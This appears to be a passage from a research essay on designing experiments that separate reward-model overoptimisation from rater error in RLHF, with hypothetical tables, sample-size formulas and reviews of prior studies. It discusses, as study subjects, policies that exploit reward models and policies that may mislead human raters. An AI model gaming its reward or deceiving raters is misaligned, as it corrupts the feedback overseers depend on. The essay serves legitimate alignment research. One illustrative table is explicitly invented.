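In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested for reward-model exploitation, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model as a simulated rater. The gold model labelled answers from a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, with little further gain after the third round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at similar divergences when the policy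 restarted from its original weights each round. The simulated rater was correct by definition, so the experiment couldn't show rater errors persisting.

In their experiments, policies that continued from the previous round's weights often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, so each round should restart from the original policy. Otherwise, old damage could look like a persistent rater error. Some overoptimisation also remained after four rounds of perfect labels. A failure that persists after relabelling therefore isn't necessarily caused by the raters, and the researchers have to check which of the gaps remains.

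Relabelling also adds data, so a control group should get the same number of new labels on the starting policy's answers. Bai and colleagues similarly matched the number of labels, but had no answer key.

### Rater labels against correct labels

To measure how much the raters' mistakes contribute, researchers can train two otherwise identical reward models on the same answers, one using the raters' verdicts and the other using the answer key. They then use each reward model to train a copy of the starting policy, stopping both copies at the same KL divergence from that policy.

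Wen and colleagues ran part of this test when they rewarded correctness directly. That removes both the raters' and the reward model's mistakes, so it can't separate their effects. A reward model trained on correct labels still makes its own errors. Sharma and colleagues also compared a reward model with an ideal judge, but they used them only to select among existing answers. No one appears to have tried the matched pair of reward models with human labels.

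Raters' labels contain random slips as well as shared biases, and slips alone make a reward model less accurate. Another reward model should therefore be trained on the answer key with random mistakes added. If raters accept 40% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones, the researchers would flip the labels on a random 40% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. The labels would then have the raters' error rates but no pattern in the errors to exploit.

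The last column is invented.

| What the policy trains on | Errors the reward can contain | Correctness after training |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key itself | None, if the key is right | 60% |
| Reward model trained on the key | Reward-model error | 56% |
| Reward model trained on the key with random mistakes | Reward-model error, made worse by noise | 55% |
| Reward model trained on raters' verdicts | The same, plus the raters' shared biases | 51% |

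In this case, the reward model's errors lowered correctness by 4 points, the raters' random mistakes by 1, and their shared biases by 4. If correctness had been the same in the last two rows, the shared biases would not have measurably reduced it, though the false positive rate could still have differed. In practice, the three losses may not simply add up, because a weak reward model can also exaggerate a bias.

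### Reward models from different rater pools

Researchers can also score a late checkpoint's answers with reward models that were not used in training. They split one rater pool's labels in half and train a reward model on each half, then train a third on the same number of labels from a different pool. All the raters should judge the same kinds of answer under the same instructions.

Suppose the policy is trained against the first half's reward model, and that model predicts 84% approval for the policy's outputs. The reward model from the other half predicts 70%, and the one from the second pool predicts 58%. About 14 points then come from quirks of a single reward model, and another 12 probably reflect judgements peculiar to the first pool. Those judgements may be errors or legitimate differences in taste, and the answer key can help settle which.

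Bai and colleagues tried the split within one pool of raters. Comparing different pools would test something close to a prediction by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who expect models trained with different rater populations to differ most on emotionally charged prompts but haven't tested this.

### Crossing policy size with reward-model size

The smallest useful experiment trains a small and a large policy against each of two reward models, one small and one large, with all models from the same family. All four combinations use the same raters, questions and training method. The table shows what each hypothesis about size implies.

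| Hypothesis | Larger policy, same reward model | Larger reward model, same policy |
|---|---|---|
| Only reward-model size affects reward-model error | Predicted − hurried stays the same at a given KL divergence | Predicted − hurried shrinks |
| Larger policies exploit reward models sooner | Predicted − hurried opens up earlier | Predicted − hurried opens up later |
| Larger policies mislead raters more | False positive rate rises on questions both policies get wrong | False positive rate does not fall back |
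| Better reward models leave rater error in place | No prediction | Predicted − hurried shrinks but hurried − correctness does not |

Gao and colleagues' results favour the first hypothesis and some of Raychev and colleagues' results weakly support the second, but both teams used gold models instead of people. Wolf and colleagues, using a single policy size, found that reward models with 160 million parameters consistently did better than ones with 70 million. No one has run a comparable test of the two hypotheses about rater error.

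The researchers should compare policies at equal KL divergence and again at equal numbers of training steps, since a larger policy may diverge from its starting point in fewer steps. They should also compare false positive rates only on questions that both policies get wrong. The larger policy will still answer more of the other questions correctly, so raters may learn to trust it and check its answers less. Mixing answers from both policies in every session would limit this effect.

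### How many human judgements it takes

Suppose hurried approval rises from 60% to 65%, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the required number of questions when both checkpoints answer the same ones:

n = 7.85 · [v₁ + v₂ − 2ρ√(v₁v₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, v is p(1 − p) for each rate, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same question at the two checkpoints. The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. With ρ = 0.3, the comparison needs 1,028 questions, each judged at both checkpoints, for a total of 2,056 judgements. With different questions at each checkpoint, ρ is 0 and the comparison needs about 1,470 questions per checkpoint. Kotawala warns that several common calculators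 give about half the correct number if the user adjusts their output for pairing in the obvious way.

Human evaluations have often been much smaller. *DMoERM* (2024), a paper on a new reward-model design, reports human judgments on 100 prompts at each of three checkpoints. By the same formula, a study with 100 paired prompts can reliably detect a difference of about 16 points. Wen and colleagues' study, with 250 questions, could detect one of about 10 points.

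The full design costs more for several reasons:

- Comparing each of three checkpoints with the start gives chance three opportunities to produce a false alarm. A simple correction raises 1,028 questions to about 1,370.
- Detecting a 5-point change in the false positive rate takes about 1,100 questions that the policy gets wrong at both checkpoints. The answer key can identify these in advance, but raters must see correct answers too, or they will learn to reject everything.
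- Detecting a 5-point change in the difference between hurried and aided approval takes roughly twice as many judgements at each checkpoint as detecting a change in either one.

One training run with 1,370 questions, four time points and both kinds of rater needs about 11,000 judgements. At 3 minutes for a hurried verdict and 20 for an aided one, these would take roughly 2,100 hours, compared with 150 for Wen and colleagues' whole human study. The four-way size grid would take more than 7,000 hours, even with each starting policy judged only once. Aided judging takes most of this time, so it would be sensible to give aided raters only a random quarter of the questions, although they could then detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

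Judgements by the same person also tend to resemble one another. If each rater judges 20 answers and the correlation among them is 0.05, the required sample size nearly doubles. Giving every rater an equal share of answers from each checkpoint avoids much of this increase, because a lenient rater then raises the approval rates of all the checkpoints together. Questions about the same passage cause a similar problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a version of the calculation for such clusters, and *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can estimate sample sizes by simulation.

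A size effect from a single training run of each combination would be weak evidence however many people judged the outputs, because results vary between runs. Wolf and colleagues repeated most of their runs with eight random seeds, while Mahmoud and colleagues had the computing budget for only one run per setting.

### Faults that could imitate either failure

A policy can look persuasive but inaccurate because it never had the information it needed, as the cut-off passages in Wen and colleagues' reading task showed. Researchers should give the policy the full material and give the reward model everything the raters can see. They should also check that the policy can improve by training it directly on the answer key. If that doesn't raise correctness by a clear margin, they can conclude little from flat correctness under the ordinary reward.

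Answer keys also contain mistakes. Suppose a question has two options, the key is wrong 5% of the time, and raters accept 90% of the answers that are actually correct and 30% of those that are actually wrong. The measured false positive rate is then 33% for a policy that is right half the time and 40% for one that is right 80% of the time, because a larger share of the answers the key marks wrong are actually right. The better policy seems to mislead raters more, even though the raters haven't changed. This could easily produce a false result in the size grid. Experts should recheck a sample of the answers that aided raters accept and the key rejects, without knowing which verdict came from the raters and which from the key.

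Raters' errors may also be correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider raters who work under shared strain. If strain affects 20% of labels and shifts those preferences by 15 percentage points, the average preference shifts by 3 points. Correlated errors make the data less informative than they appear. For example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the actual correlation among RLHF raters.

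In the proposed study, raters might judge checkpoint 1 in a quiet week and checkpoint 3 in a stressful one, so that a change in the raters looks like an effect of training. Mixing all the checkpoints in each session prevents this. Mixing doesn't remove a bias already present in the training labels, and a test on held-out labels from the same raters won't reveal that bias. Comparing the rater pools might reveal it, if the pools work under different conditions.

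Some labels may express no stable preference. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF labels measure real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a dataset of harm ratings, people gave scores more than 30 points apart to 17% of pairs of prompts that meant the same thing.

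These inconsistencies didn't cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters in the harm dataset gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The result therefore depends on which raters are counted, but this doesn't show that the remaining raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

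Unstable labels make the two failures harder to tell apart, because a reward model can't accurately represent a preference that changes with the wording. Researchers should repeat some questions in later sessions and reword others, then report the results with and without the least consistent raters. If the difference between the approval the reward model predicts and the approval raters give in a hurry appears in only one of these analyses, it isn't good evidence of exploitation. Labels are probably more stable for checkable answers than for judgements about values. These checks don't detect rater error, though, because a rater can be consistent and wrong.

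### Why tasks without a checkable answer resist the method

Many of the qualities that developers use RLHF to train have no answer key. With a condolence letter, for example, the study can still detect reward-model exploitation by comparing the approval the reward model predicts with the approval hurried raters give. But it can't measure correctness, so rising approval could mean a better letter or a more manipulative one.

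Aided approval is only a partial substitute. If people like a letter less after an hour's thought, they may have noticed a fault, or they may have lost the spontaneous reaction the letter was supposed to produce.

What R* means depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may stand in for the developer, provide evidence about some independent fact, or represent the public with authority to decide how a system should behave. When they stand in for the developer, the developer's own careful verdict can serve as R*. When they provide evidence, R* is the fact itself. When they have authority, there is no outside answer for their decision to match, so R-human − R* has no clear meaning. Their decision can still go wrong, for example if the group is unrepresentative or has been misinformed, but comparing it with a reference answer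 wouldn't reveal the error.

Coyne recommends dividing a judgement into separate dimensions and choosing the right role for each. This would extend the experiment to some open-ended tasks. For an answer about a medical decision, experts could check the factual claims and patients could judge whether the tone is kind. The researchers could also plant errors in otherwise good answers, as McAleese and colleagues did with computer code, and count how many the raters miss at each checkpoint. However, the errors that survive training against a reward model may be of kinds that nobody thought to plant.
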